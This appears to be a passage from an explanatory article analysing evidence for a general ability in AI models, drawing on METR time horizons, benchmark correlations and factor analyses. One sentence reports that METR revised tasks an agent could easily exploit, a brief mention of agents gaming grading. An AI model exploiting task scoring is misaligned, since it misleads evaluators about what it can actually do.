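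The correlation of 0.38 needs some caution because a few long tasks that several models unexpectedly solve could have a large influence on it. The excess is based on a ratio, so it can reach 19 when predicted success is 5% but can't be higher than 0.05 when predicted success is 95%.

Mistakes in the human times would also make models' results agree. If METR rates a task at an hour when it takes twenty minutes, every model will seem to do better than predicted. Twenty-one of the HCAST times are researchers' estimates, and the others come only from people who succeeded, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Faulty grading affects all models in a similar way. For its revised suite of January 2026, METR removed 15 tasks and changed the definition or human time of 53 more, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily exploit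 it.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for a task property that could explain the excess. They had noticed that agents struggled in "messier" conditions, so they rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 yes-or-no factors, including whether mistakes are irreversible, whether the environment changes on its own, and whether the agent cannot check its answer. The average task had 3.2 factors and none had more than 8, while the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

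On HCAST tasks, each additional messiness factor was associated with a drop of about 8.1 percentage points in success rate relative to what task length predicts. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the difference between observed and predicted success (R² = 0.25). The relationship may be weaker for other models, because the researchers chose factors they expected to be difficult for the models of the time. The ratings are also subjective. Rein told AXRP that one colleague would call hardly any of the tasks messy, since they are all scored by an algorithm and come with instructions on what to do.

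In one small experiment, researchers took a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and made the prompt vaguer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate unexpectedly rose from 34% to 50%. The original prompt mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that phrase, found nothing and guessed. The vaguer prompt led it to search more widely.

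Messier tasks were harder, but models improved on them at a similar pace to less messy ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the less messy half. This would be expected if messiness simply makes a task harder for every model. If messy tasks depended on a separate ability that developers were neglecting, models should have improved more slowly on them.

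A later exploratory analysis of METR's tasks tested about 25 other properties. GPT-5.4 explored each HCAST and RE-Bench task and graded it on properties such as whether an agent can easily check its score and whether the task resembles common training material. The analysis compared these grades with how far four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, were on average above or below the success rate predicted from task length. It found almost no relationship. Only one property, whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, was significant in the expected direction, and then only barely and on one of three measures. The confidence intervals were wide, so this is weak evidence that the properties don't matter. The tasks may also be too similar to one another for any effect to appear.

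The shared excess provides little evidence about general ability, whatever its explanation. The Rasch model estimates a task's difficulty from the agents' own results, so if every agent does unexpectedly well or badly on a task, the model would rate that task as easier or harder. A group of tasks on which some agents do better than their overall ability predicts and others do worse would be evidence against a single ability.

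### Failing on the same task and failing in the same way

Two agents that both fail a task get the same score, even if they fail for different reasons. Multiple-choice questions give more information, because two models that are both wrong can choose the same wrong answer or different ones. With four options, models that picked at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. If they agree more often than that, the difficulty of the questions alone doesn't explain it.

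*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this kind of agreement for 349 models from a Hugging Face dataset and 71 from HELM, two large collections of language-model results. Models agreed substantially even when both were wrong. This agreement reached 97% for two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds vision to a closely related text-only model. More accurate models agreed more, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. Accuracy and the other characteristics in the regression explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in agreement across three datasets. The third dataset covered 20 models that rated résumés.

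Models could make the same errors because they share training data or because of the questions themselves. Accurate models mostly miss the hardest questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will also be counted as making the same error. Whatever the cause, this agreement between models can arise whether they have one general ability or many separate ones.

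Agent tasks usually have no fixed list of wrong answers, so researchers have to read what the agent did. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoned the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
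| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 often got stuck in a loop, while o1 more often submitted an answer before checking it or looking at everything it needed. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones. Even so, the comparison suggests that two models with similar passes and failures can have different weaknesses. It also fits the idea that a bottleneck, here recovery from errors, can limit performance on many tasks at once and then disappear.

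### Shared errors in time horizons

Agreement between models has a useful consequence for METR's best-known result, the growth of the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues estimate each model's horizon with a relative of the Rasch model that uses human time as the difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The result depends on the tasks chosen, and METR's mostly involve software, so horizons in other fields may differ.

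Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models. If METR happened to choose easy hour-long tasks, every model near that level would look better than it is. Because the models agree about which tasks are easy, their horizons are too high or too low together:

measured log horizon = true log horizon + shared error + the model's own error

Comparing two models' measured values removes the error they share. Suppose two models released a year apart have true horizons of 30 and 120 minutes, and unusually easy tasks inflate both by 50%, to 45 and 180 minutes. The later horizon is still four times the earlier one, so the doubling time is still six months.

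Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. They estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In METR's estimates on the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes.

An error in the level also matters less for long-range forecasts than an error in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. The horizon would then reach a working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be delayed by 0.6 years if the true horizons were half as long, but by 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long.

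Errors cancel in a comparison of two models only if they affect both equally, and results from the revised suite indicate that they cancel only in part. The revised suite has 228 tasks, including more than twice as many tasks of at least eight hours as the original suite. In the January 2026 results, the time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the original suite and about 61 times on the revised one, a difference of roughly one and a quarter doublings over the same period. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

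METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and relatively little to the change in evaluation software. GPT-4's time horizon depends largely on tasks that take a few minutes, while GPT-5's depends on tasks that take hours. The errors in these two groups of tasks may differ, so models of similar ability probably share more of their error than models released years apart. The trend across models is more certain than any single model's horizon, but it still depends on the choice of tasks.

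### From agreement to ability

Testing whether agents differ in a general ability requires comparing tasks, which are the columns of the score matrix, and METR's averages allow one rough comparison of this kind. Average success on HCAST and on RE-Bench correlates at about 0.69 across the 14 models with scores on both, and at about 0.77 across the 12 from GPT-4 onwards. But these models improved at almost everything over two years or more, and RE-Bench has only seven tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HCAST (0.58 against 0.46) and worse on RE-Bench (0.04 against 0.11), but a difference that small on seven tasks could easily be chance.

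Ge and colleagues offer a more direct test by predicting whether a particular agent will solve a particular coding task. Besides SWE-bench Verified and GSO, they use SWE-bench Pro, which covers harder issues from more varied repositories, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work at a command line. They estimate an agent's ability by adding separate scores for its model and its scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 3.33 and mini-SWE-agent, a common scaffold, scores −0.46, so the pair scores 2.87. The average task difficulty is −0.87 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 on SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 on GSO. The Rasch formula gives the pair about a 98%, 92% and 49% chance, respectively, of solving a task of average difficulty on these benchmarks. The estimates leave out tasks that no agent solved, so they make the benchmarks look somewhat easier than they are.

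The table gives how often each kind of prediction ranks a success above a failure, where guessing would give 50%.

| What the prediction uses | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's success rate on other tasks | 72% | 66% | 72% | 73% |
| The agent's ability and a description of the new task | 84% | 76% | 79% | 79% |
| The task's success rate among other agents | 85% | – | – | 84% |
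| Model ability, scaffold ability and task difficulty, for a new pairing | 93% | – | – | 92% |
| One ability and one difficulty, fitted to all results | 95% | 92% | 92% | 93% |

The first row is the most relevant to general ability. If results on different tasks did not correlate across agents, an agent's record on other tasks would not help predict its result on a new one, and the figure would be about 50%. The actual figures are 66% to 73%, so agents that do well on some tasks in a benchmark also tend to do well on the rest. However, all the tasks within a benchmark are of one broad kind, and some of the predictive success must come from pooling old and new models, as the data include models as far apart as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

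Other agents' results on a task are a better predictor of whether an agent will solve it than that agent's results on other tasks (85% versus 72% on SWE-bench Verified). The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different held-out data, but it agrees with Krsteski and Meyer's finding that predictions get much worse when they don't account for task difficulty.

Ge and colleagues could predict part of that difficulty before any agent had attempted the task. They had Claude Opus 4.6 grade each task on features such as how complex the fix is and how easy it is to verify, and had GPT-5.4 explore the code. They also used a numerical summary of the task's text. Information about the solution and tests improved the predictions. On SWE-bench Verified, graded features of the problem statement alone gave 79%, and adding features of the repository, tests and solution raised this to 85%.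 These results are consistent with the failed search for properties that explain METR's excess success rates, because Ge and colleagues predicted a task's whole difficulty, while that search covered only what remained after removing the effect of human time.

Predictions across benchmarks were weaker. Using only a model's success rate on the other three benchmarks, Ge and colleagues got 57% on SWE-bench Pro and 64% on GSO. Their best predictors, which also used features of the tasks, reached 70% and 74%, while a statistical model fitted to all the results reached 91% on both. These results are weak evidence that ability hardly carries over from one coding benchmark to another, because a model's simple success rate also depends on which benchmarks it attempted and in which scaffolds. SWE-bench Pro and GSO, by contrast, run every model in a single scaffold. The models on these two benchmarks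 may also differ less in ability than those on older leaderboards.

The split between model and scaffold works well for new pairings of a model and a scaffold that both appear elsewhere in the data. It also gives a useful starting estimate for a new agent. Before the agent had attempted any tasks on SWE-bench Verified, the sum of its model's ability and its scaffold's ability was about as accurate as an estimate from ten randomly chosen tasks.

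Ge and colleagues conclude that model and scaffold contribute independently, but their data give only limited support for this. Using the larger of the two abilities predicts held-out results on SWE-bench Verified almost as well as using their sum (93.7% against 93.9%). Also, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once, so nobody can tell whether each of these is good in general or just suits its only model. The researchers expect the independence to weaken as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

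Every model that Ge and colleagues fitted gives each agent one ability score that applies to all tasks. The models' accuracy shows that a single score is useful for predicting coding results, but the researchers did not check whether a second score would improve the predictions. An agent might be unusually good at making programs faster but poor at fixing bugs, and a single score would average the two. Such differences would be easiest to find by comparing benchmarks that require different kinds of work.

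## Evidence from correlations between benchmarks

Benchmarks that test different kinds of work allow a broader comparison than coding tasks alone, and most rank AI models in similar orders. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in its public database. Unlike METR's average of 0.73, which is a correlation between models across tasks, this one is between benchmarks across models, so it does bear on general ability. But the models span several years, and each correlation is based on relatively few of them.

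### Epoch AI's rank correlations

Epoch correlated ranks rather than scores because progress on a benchmark is uneven. Once models approach the maximum score, for example, further improvement hardly shows. Spearman's rank correlation compares each model's position on one benchmark with its position on the other:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models with scores on both benchmarks, and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two. The coefficient is 1 if both benchmarks rank the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

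Epoch AI kept only benchmarks that had at least five models in common with each of the others, and sorted them by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch's summary gives the number of benchmarks as 17, but its analysis gives 15 and swaps the two medians. Its newsletter also gives 15 benchmarks (105 pairs), but matches the summary in giving the higher median for benchmarks in the same category.

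The benchmarks also correlate strongly with Epoch's summary score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (median 0.90, range 0.46 to 0.96). This adds little evidence, because the index uses the same benchmarks as inputs. If 15 tests all correlate with each other at 0.73, each will correlate with their average at about 0.86, whatever makes them correlate.

Epoch describes the correlations as nearly as high across categories as within them. Pooling models of different ages may hide part of the gap, because a shared trend over time raises both figures towards 1. The range formula from the discussion of pooling gives a rough idea of the correlations among models of the same age:

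| Share of variance from the trend | Same category | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

If the trend accounted for 60% of the variance, a model that was unusually good at mathematics for its date would probably do well on other mathematics tests, but would be only slightly more likely to be good at coding than other models from the same time. Epoch doesn't estimate the trend's share, so its medians are compatible with any row of the table.

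The positive correlations among capability benchmarks don't necessarily extend to everything that evaluators measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a 2026 study of 56 capability and safety benchmarks, found generally strong positive correlations within each group, but weak or negative correlations between capability and safety benchmarks. This is little evidence against a general ability, since many safety tests measure what a model is willing to do rather than what it can do.

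### Correlations over four or five models

Epoch's minimum of five shared models is low. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of these (12%) correlate at 0.7 or more with any given ranking. A correlation of 0.73 over five models has a 95% interval of roughly −0.43 to 0.98. Over 20 models, the interval is about 0.42 to 0.89. The median over 105 pairs is much more reliable than any single correlation, but less reliable than 105 separate studies would be, because the same models appear in many of the pairs.

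Some comparisons use even fewer models. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find the internal feature of a small language model that represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text. They ran ten agents and compared the results of four of them with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general summary score.

| Model | Position on the index | Position on SAEScientist-Bench |
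|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 | 3 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, which Tan and colleagues call a strong correlation. But four models have only 24 possible orders. One matches the index exactly and three others swap a single pair of neighbours, so a random order would do at least this well 4 times in 24, or 17% of the time. Even a perfect match would not be significant by the usual two-sided test, because the smallest p-value that test can give with four models is 0.083, as *CivWorldBench* (2026) notes about its own four-model comparison.

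Of the three parts of the SAEScientist-Bench score, only the one measuring how selectively the feature responds to the concept correlated perfectly with the index. That result depended on Grok 4.6 beating GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.08 points, though each model's score varied by 0.8 to 0.9 points from run to run. If the two had swapped places, the correlation would have been 0.8. The other two parts correlated at only 0.4.

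### One large component and many missing scores

Pairwise correlations do not show whether one dimension can summarise the whole table. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, addresses this with a principal component analysis of the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Burnham kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. For models run at several reasoning settings, he used the best result.

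The first component captures about half the variance, and its weights are all positive and fairly even. The twelve largest run from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. These twelve include some agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified and GSO, but none that test desktop computer use. This general component therefore reflects question answering, mathematics and coding more than computer use.

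A first component that explains half the variance indicates weaker correlations than a median of 0.73. If the benchmarks were standardised and 20 to 39 of them remained after filtering, their average correlation was at most about 0.49. The two analyses use different benchmarks and models, so the figures need not match. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, compared 18 models on only five measures. Its first component explained 48.7% of the variance, but the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22.

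Burnham also had to fill in missing scores. He estimated a model's missing score on a benchmark by averaging the scores of the five models with the most similar results on other benchmarks, giving closer models more weight. Such gaps are hard to avoid in public results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), for example, covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but its score matrix is only 23.3% full.

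This can make the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.3 because both depend partly on a model's general level, and the rest of each score is independent. Averaging five models of the same general level preserves the general part but cuts the variance of the rest to a fifth. If half the scores on each benchmark are filled in this way:

- covariance stays at 0.3
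- variance falls from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 0.72
- correlation rises to 0.3 / 0.72 = 0.42

Real neighbours would match less closely than those in this example, so the effect in Epoch's data may be smaller. Filling in gaps here exaggerates a shared dimension that already exists. In a small table, it can also amplify chance similarities.

Burnham compared the components with those from random data of the same shape to judge which were real. The first was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. This comparison corrects for the effect of filling in missing values only if the random data had the same values missing and went through the same procedure.

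### The "Claudiness" component

The second component separates models by the kind of test they do relatively well on. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
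| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will land from an image | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham first thought it meant being good at agent tasks and bad at vision and, oddly, mathematics. A colleague he showed it to said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models are all from Anthropic (two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4), and the five lowest are all from OpenAI (GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o).

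GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both score near the bottom on this component, although they differ enormously in overall ability. A low score means that a model's agent results are weak relative to its vision and mathematics results, not that the model is a bad agent. An average across all the tests would hide this relative weakness.

The component is still weak evidence. It is only borderline significant, and filling in a Claude model's missing scores from other Claude models could make the family look more distinctive than it is. The models that score highest and lowest on the component date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have different profiles.

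### Deep and contingent worlds

Burnham considers two possible explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variance. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and improving each takes completely separate work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

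Past AI systems include examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same in either world, because training each skill separately can also make every new model better than the last at everything. Burnham sees the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, and its models have not been exceptional at advanced mathematics without extra investment there. He takes this as a sign that gains in one area spread only partly to others.

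The component is evidence against the purest version of the deep world, in which developers could not give their models different strengths, but many intermediate possibilities remain. Models could have a narrower ability for agent tasks alongside a general one, as psychologists suppose people have verbal and spatial abilities alongside a general one. The component could also have a simpler cause, such as weaker image processing, which would lower a model's scores on VideoMME and VPCT regardless of its reasoning ability but would not explain the mathematics result.

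Burnham thinks the heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence for the contingent world. Developers now buy or build practice environments for particular industries, which seems unnecessary if improving one ability improves all the others. But they might buy or build these environments even if the training carried over well to other tasks.

He suggests testing an ability that developers have not trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which abilities qualify. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the choice of test.

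Forecasts depend on which world we are in. In the contingent world, models can keep improving at everything, but only if developers keep investing in each improvement separately.

### Why general tests may fail to predict agent results

Some studies find much weaker correlations than Epoch's. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared five general benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics with four agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, and the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench, a test of customer service. Most of the correlations were negative. Six models that scored 86 to 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

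Qin and colleagues selected 12 models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and three versions of Qwen3. They took the scores from developers' reports. Some scores were missing, so the number of models varies between comparisons. Even with all 12, a correlation would need an absolute value above about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level.

The general and agent scores also come from different versions of each model. The general scores are for the base model, which has only learned to predict text, while the agent scores are for the version that developers trained further to follow instructions. Much of a model's skill as an agent may come from that further training. The weak correlations therefore show only that a base model's test results are a poor predictor of the finished agent's performance, not that general and agent abilities are unrelated.

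The narrow range of general scores matters too. Most of the MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics) scores fall between 80 and 90, while scores on SWE-bench Verified run from about 20 to over 60. If a correlation is r over a wide range of models, and a narrower group has only a fraction u of the original spread on the general test, the correlation in that group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.73 and u = 0.25, this gives a correlation of 0.26. In a sample of 12, a true correlation of 0.26 would come out negative about one time in five. The correlations all use the same few models, so one unusual model could make several of them negative at once.

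APTBench itself also shows the effect of range. Qin and colleagues made this set of multiple-choice and text-completion questions from records of agent tasks, and tested 14 base models on it. Average scores on the software-engineering and research questions correlate at 0.92 across all 14 models, but at only 0.77 without the three smallest.

Qin and colleagues report that APTBench scores correlate much better with SWE-bench Verified than the general benchmarks do, which suggests that a test's content matters as well as its spread. They also note that a few models, particularly GLM-4.5, did well on all the agent benchmarks, and suggest that these models might have a general "agentic ability". *PACE* (2026) is more optimistic about non-agent tests. It argues that software tasks require planning, coding and checking, all of which cheaper tests already measure, so a well-chosen set of ordinary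 questions should predict agent results.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a high correlation. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual skills that agents need, correlates at 0.67 with a general test of visual reasoning, 0.59 with GPQA Diamond and 0.44 with a test of reading charts. The paper calls these correlations low and cites them as a reason for a specialised benchmark. Epoch's median correlation between benchmarks in different categories is almost the same as the highest of these figures, but Epoch takes it as evidence of a common factor. Both readings are defensible, because at 0.67 one test accounts for about 45% of the variation in ranks on the other, which is consistent with both a large common factor and many differences in rank order.

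### Correlations among agent benchmarks

Two studies from 2026 focus on agents. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses 29,923 runs on nine agent benchmarks, whose tasks include browsing websites, airline customer service and reproducing scientific results. The runs cover 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model.

Instead of correlating benchmarks directly, Hardy and colleagues split each model's ability into a part common to all the benchmarks and a part specific to each one. Their standard deviations, on the same scale as the Rasch formula, are 0.78 and 0.52. These imply a correlation between a model's abilities on two different benchmarks of

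0.78² / (0.78² + 0.52²) ≈ 0.69

This estimate is close to Epoch's 0.68, but it excludes the noise from testing each model on a limited number of tasks, which tends to lower correlations like Epoch's. It is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the specific part is 0.12 to 0.80, which alone would allow correlations from 0.49 to 0.98.

The estimate describes a model's average over many scaffolds. If each benchmark used a single, different scaffold, the same analysis would imply a correlation of only about 0.46, because how well a scaffold works depends on the model. Leaderboards that use a separate scaffold for each benchmark may therefore understate how closely models' abilities on different benchmarks are related.

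Hardy and colleagues also compared their estimates of the common part with four outside benchmarks. On average, the estimates and the outside benchmark ranked about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. Three of these comparisons used only six or seven models, and the researchers say the result is "not proof of a universal one-dimensional agent capability".

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, avoided the problem of missing scores by running every model on every benchmark. They tested eight models, each in two scaffolds, on 54 benchmarks. Some of these were originally question-and-answer tests, but here the models could use tools. In the 16-by-54 table of scores, a single component explains most of the variation, and the scaffolds add one further dimension.

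A table with only 16 rows will always look fairly simple, since it can have at most 15 components. In random data of the same size, the largest component would explain roughly 15% of the variance, so one that explains most of the variance is well beyond chance. But the eight models range from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and a developer's largest model would outscore its smallest on almost any benchmark. This is the same range effect that occurs with models of different ages, except that here it comes from differences in size.

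To find how many benchmarks could represent the rest, Shi and colleagues chose them one at a time until every remaining benchmark correlated at 0.7 or more with at least one of those chosen. This took 12. One would have been enough if all the benchmarks correlated that strongly with one another, so many pairs must fall below 0.7 despite the large first component. Some of the weaker correlations may come from saturated benchmarks, since the best models score above 90% on 13 of the 54, and small differences near the maximum are mostly noise. But difficulty doesn't explain all of them. BigCodeBench, a hard coding test, was largely predictable from other benchmarks, while FinanceAgent and LabBench, which test specialised work in finance and biology, were not.

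## Evidence from factor analysis of many models

Since 2023, researchers have applied factor analysis to increasingly large collections of language models, in one case more than 4,000, to find out how many separate abilities explain the correlations between benchmarks. They usually find a strong general factor. It is less clear how much of that factor reflects model size, test format or the mix of models in the collection, and whether it is as strong among models released around the same time.

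### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which the researchers interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) placed about 100 models in a space of only a few dimensions. In their account, a model's position depends on its training compute, and model families differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into capability. This account is compatible with models having one underlying ability or many.

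Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks, which they sorted into four broad kinds of ability. Their general factor accounts for about 66% of the variance, more than the 40 to 50% usual in people, but they prefer to call it achievement rather than intelligence. According to Krakauer's summary, they found that it resembles crystallised intelligence, meaning what a person has learned, and saw little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The size of the factor doesn't distinguish achievement from intelligence, because a student who has studied more for every subject will also do better in every exam.

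A finding of three factors need not conflict with a finding of one, because reasoning, comprehension and language modelling may correlate with each other and so share a general factor. The number of factors a study can find also depends on its number of tests, since it normally takes at least three tests to identify a factor. Maimon and colleagues (2025), in *IQ Test for LLMs*, ran 60 models on 44 tasks and described the results with a small set of skills. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single general factor in the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks. A study with 44 tasks can detect many more narrow factors than one with ten. But 44 tasks also have 946 pairwise correlations, and 60 models give only imprecise estimates of them. A correlation of 0.5, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about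 0.28 to 0.67, so some of the finer structure could be due to chance.

Haznitrama and colleagues also show how uneven models can be despite a general factor. They adapted three psychological tests for language models and ran ten models on them. In one test, the model opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes it has already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.99 when it also got a text description that added no new information about them. People did about equally well with images and text. If all models share a weakness like this, it doesn't change the correlations between tests.

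### Six rival structures

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six explanations of the same results, which come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public collection of test results, and cover 4,287 models submitted by March 2025. (This is a different study from *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, by Hardy, Azam and colleagues.) The six benchmarks are MMLU-Pro (knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), BBH (varied reasoning problems), MATH Level 5 (hard school mathematics), MuSR (reasoning that combines many pieces of information) and IFEval (following instructions that a program can check).

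The simplest structure has a separate, uncorrelated ability for each benchmark. At the other extreme, performance on every question depends on a single general factor. The correlated-factor structure has a separate ability for each benchmark but allows any two of them to correlate. The hierarchical structure also has separate abilities, which correlate because each depends partly on a general ability.

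The bifactor structure lets every question depend directly on two things, general ability *g* and a factor *s* specific to its benchmark:

result on a question = a × g + c × s + remainder

The general factor does not correlate with the specific factors. With standardised scores, two questions that both have a = 0.6 and c = 0.4 correlate at 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 if they come from the same benchmark, and at 0.6² = 0.36 if they come from different ones. In a hierarchical structure, the ratio of a to c must be the same for every question in a benchmark. A bifactor structure does not require this, so one GPQA question can depend almost entirely on general ability and another mostly on the GPQA-specific factor. The sixth structure is a bifactor model whose specific factors may correlate with each other.

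The benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions between them, far too many to fit at once. Hardy and colleagues therefore drew a small sample of questions from each benchmark, fitted all six structures, and repeated this 400 times. These are the median results:

| Structure | CFI (good: 0.95 or more) | SRMR (good: 0.08 or less) | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
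| One general factor | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Correlated factors | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Hierarchical | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Bifactor | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a structure reproduces the observed correlations than a baseline that assumes no correlations. The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the structure implies. Held-out accuracy is how often the fitted structure ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one when both were left out of the fitting.

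The jump from 0.31 to 0.70 in the first column is the best evidence here for something shared across benchmarks, since the structure with independent factors rules that out. But no structure reaches the usual standard on CFI or SRMR. All except independent factors pass a third test, RMSEA, which measures misfit relative to the simplicity of the structure. Hardy and colleagues warn that statisticians set such thresholds using smaller samples and fewer questions, and that trivial errors can count heavily in a sample as large as theirs. That warning applies less to the SRMR, because a typical error of 0.12 in a correlation is not trivial.

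Held-out accuracy is weak evidence about general ability. The independent-factor structure scores 0.90, higher than a single general factor and nearly as high as the bifactor structure. This is because a mathematics question's difficulty and a model's results on other mathematics questions are enough to predict whether the model will solve it, regardless of whether mathematics correlates with instruction following. The low accuracy of the correlated-factor structure is harder to explain. It may come from how the software estimated the models' abilities rather than from the structure itself, since the hierarchical structure is a special case of the correlated-factor structure and reproduces the correlations equally well.

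Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure as a compromise between fit, prediction and simplicity. To see how much of its advantage came from flexibility alone, they shuffled the questions among the benchmarks and refitted the bifactor structure. Averaged over all samples, CFI was 0.76 for one general factor, 0.84 for the bifactor structure with the true labels, and 0.80 with shuffled labels. Nearly half of the improvement remains when the questions are grouped at random. Bifactor models fitted to human data also tend to exaggerate the general factor, and the researchers point out that nobody has checked whether the same happens with language models.

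The specific factors are also hard to measure. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly consistent estimate, reliability is 0.85 for the general factor, 0.68 for the IFEval factor and 0.62 for the MATH factor. It is between 0.25 and 0.29 for the MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MuSR factors. More questions per benchmark would raise all these figures, but small samples of the last four benchmarks measure little that is distinctive once general ability is removed.

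### Correlation that no structure explains

Even the best-fitting structures leave some correlation between questions unexplained, which is called local dependence. Hardy and colleagues looked for it by testing how much the fit would improve if each pair of questions could correlate beyond what the factors explain. They found persistent links between questions, including some from different benchmarks. On the whole, every structure underestimated how strongly the benchmarks are related.

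Results on different questions may also be correlated because of habits that have little to do with the ability being tested, such as how a model formats its answers. Suppose that three in ten models always use a format the grader rejects, and that the rest have an independent 50% chance of solving each of two questions. Each question then has a success rate of 35%, and 17.5% of models solve both, compared with 12.25% if the results were unrelated. The correlation is 0.23, although the questions share no skill except using an accepted format. If the format affects questions in several benchmarks, a factor analysis will either leave this correlation unexplained or count it towards the general factor.

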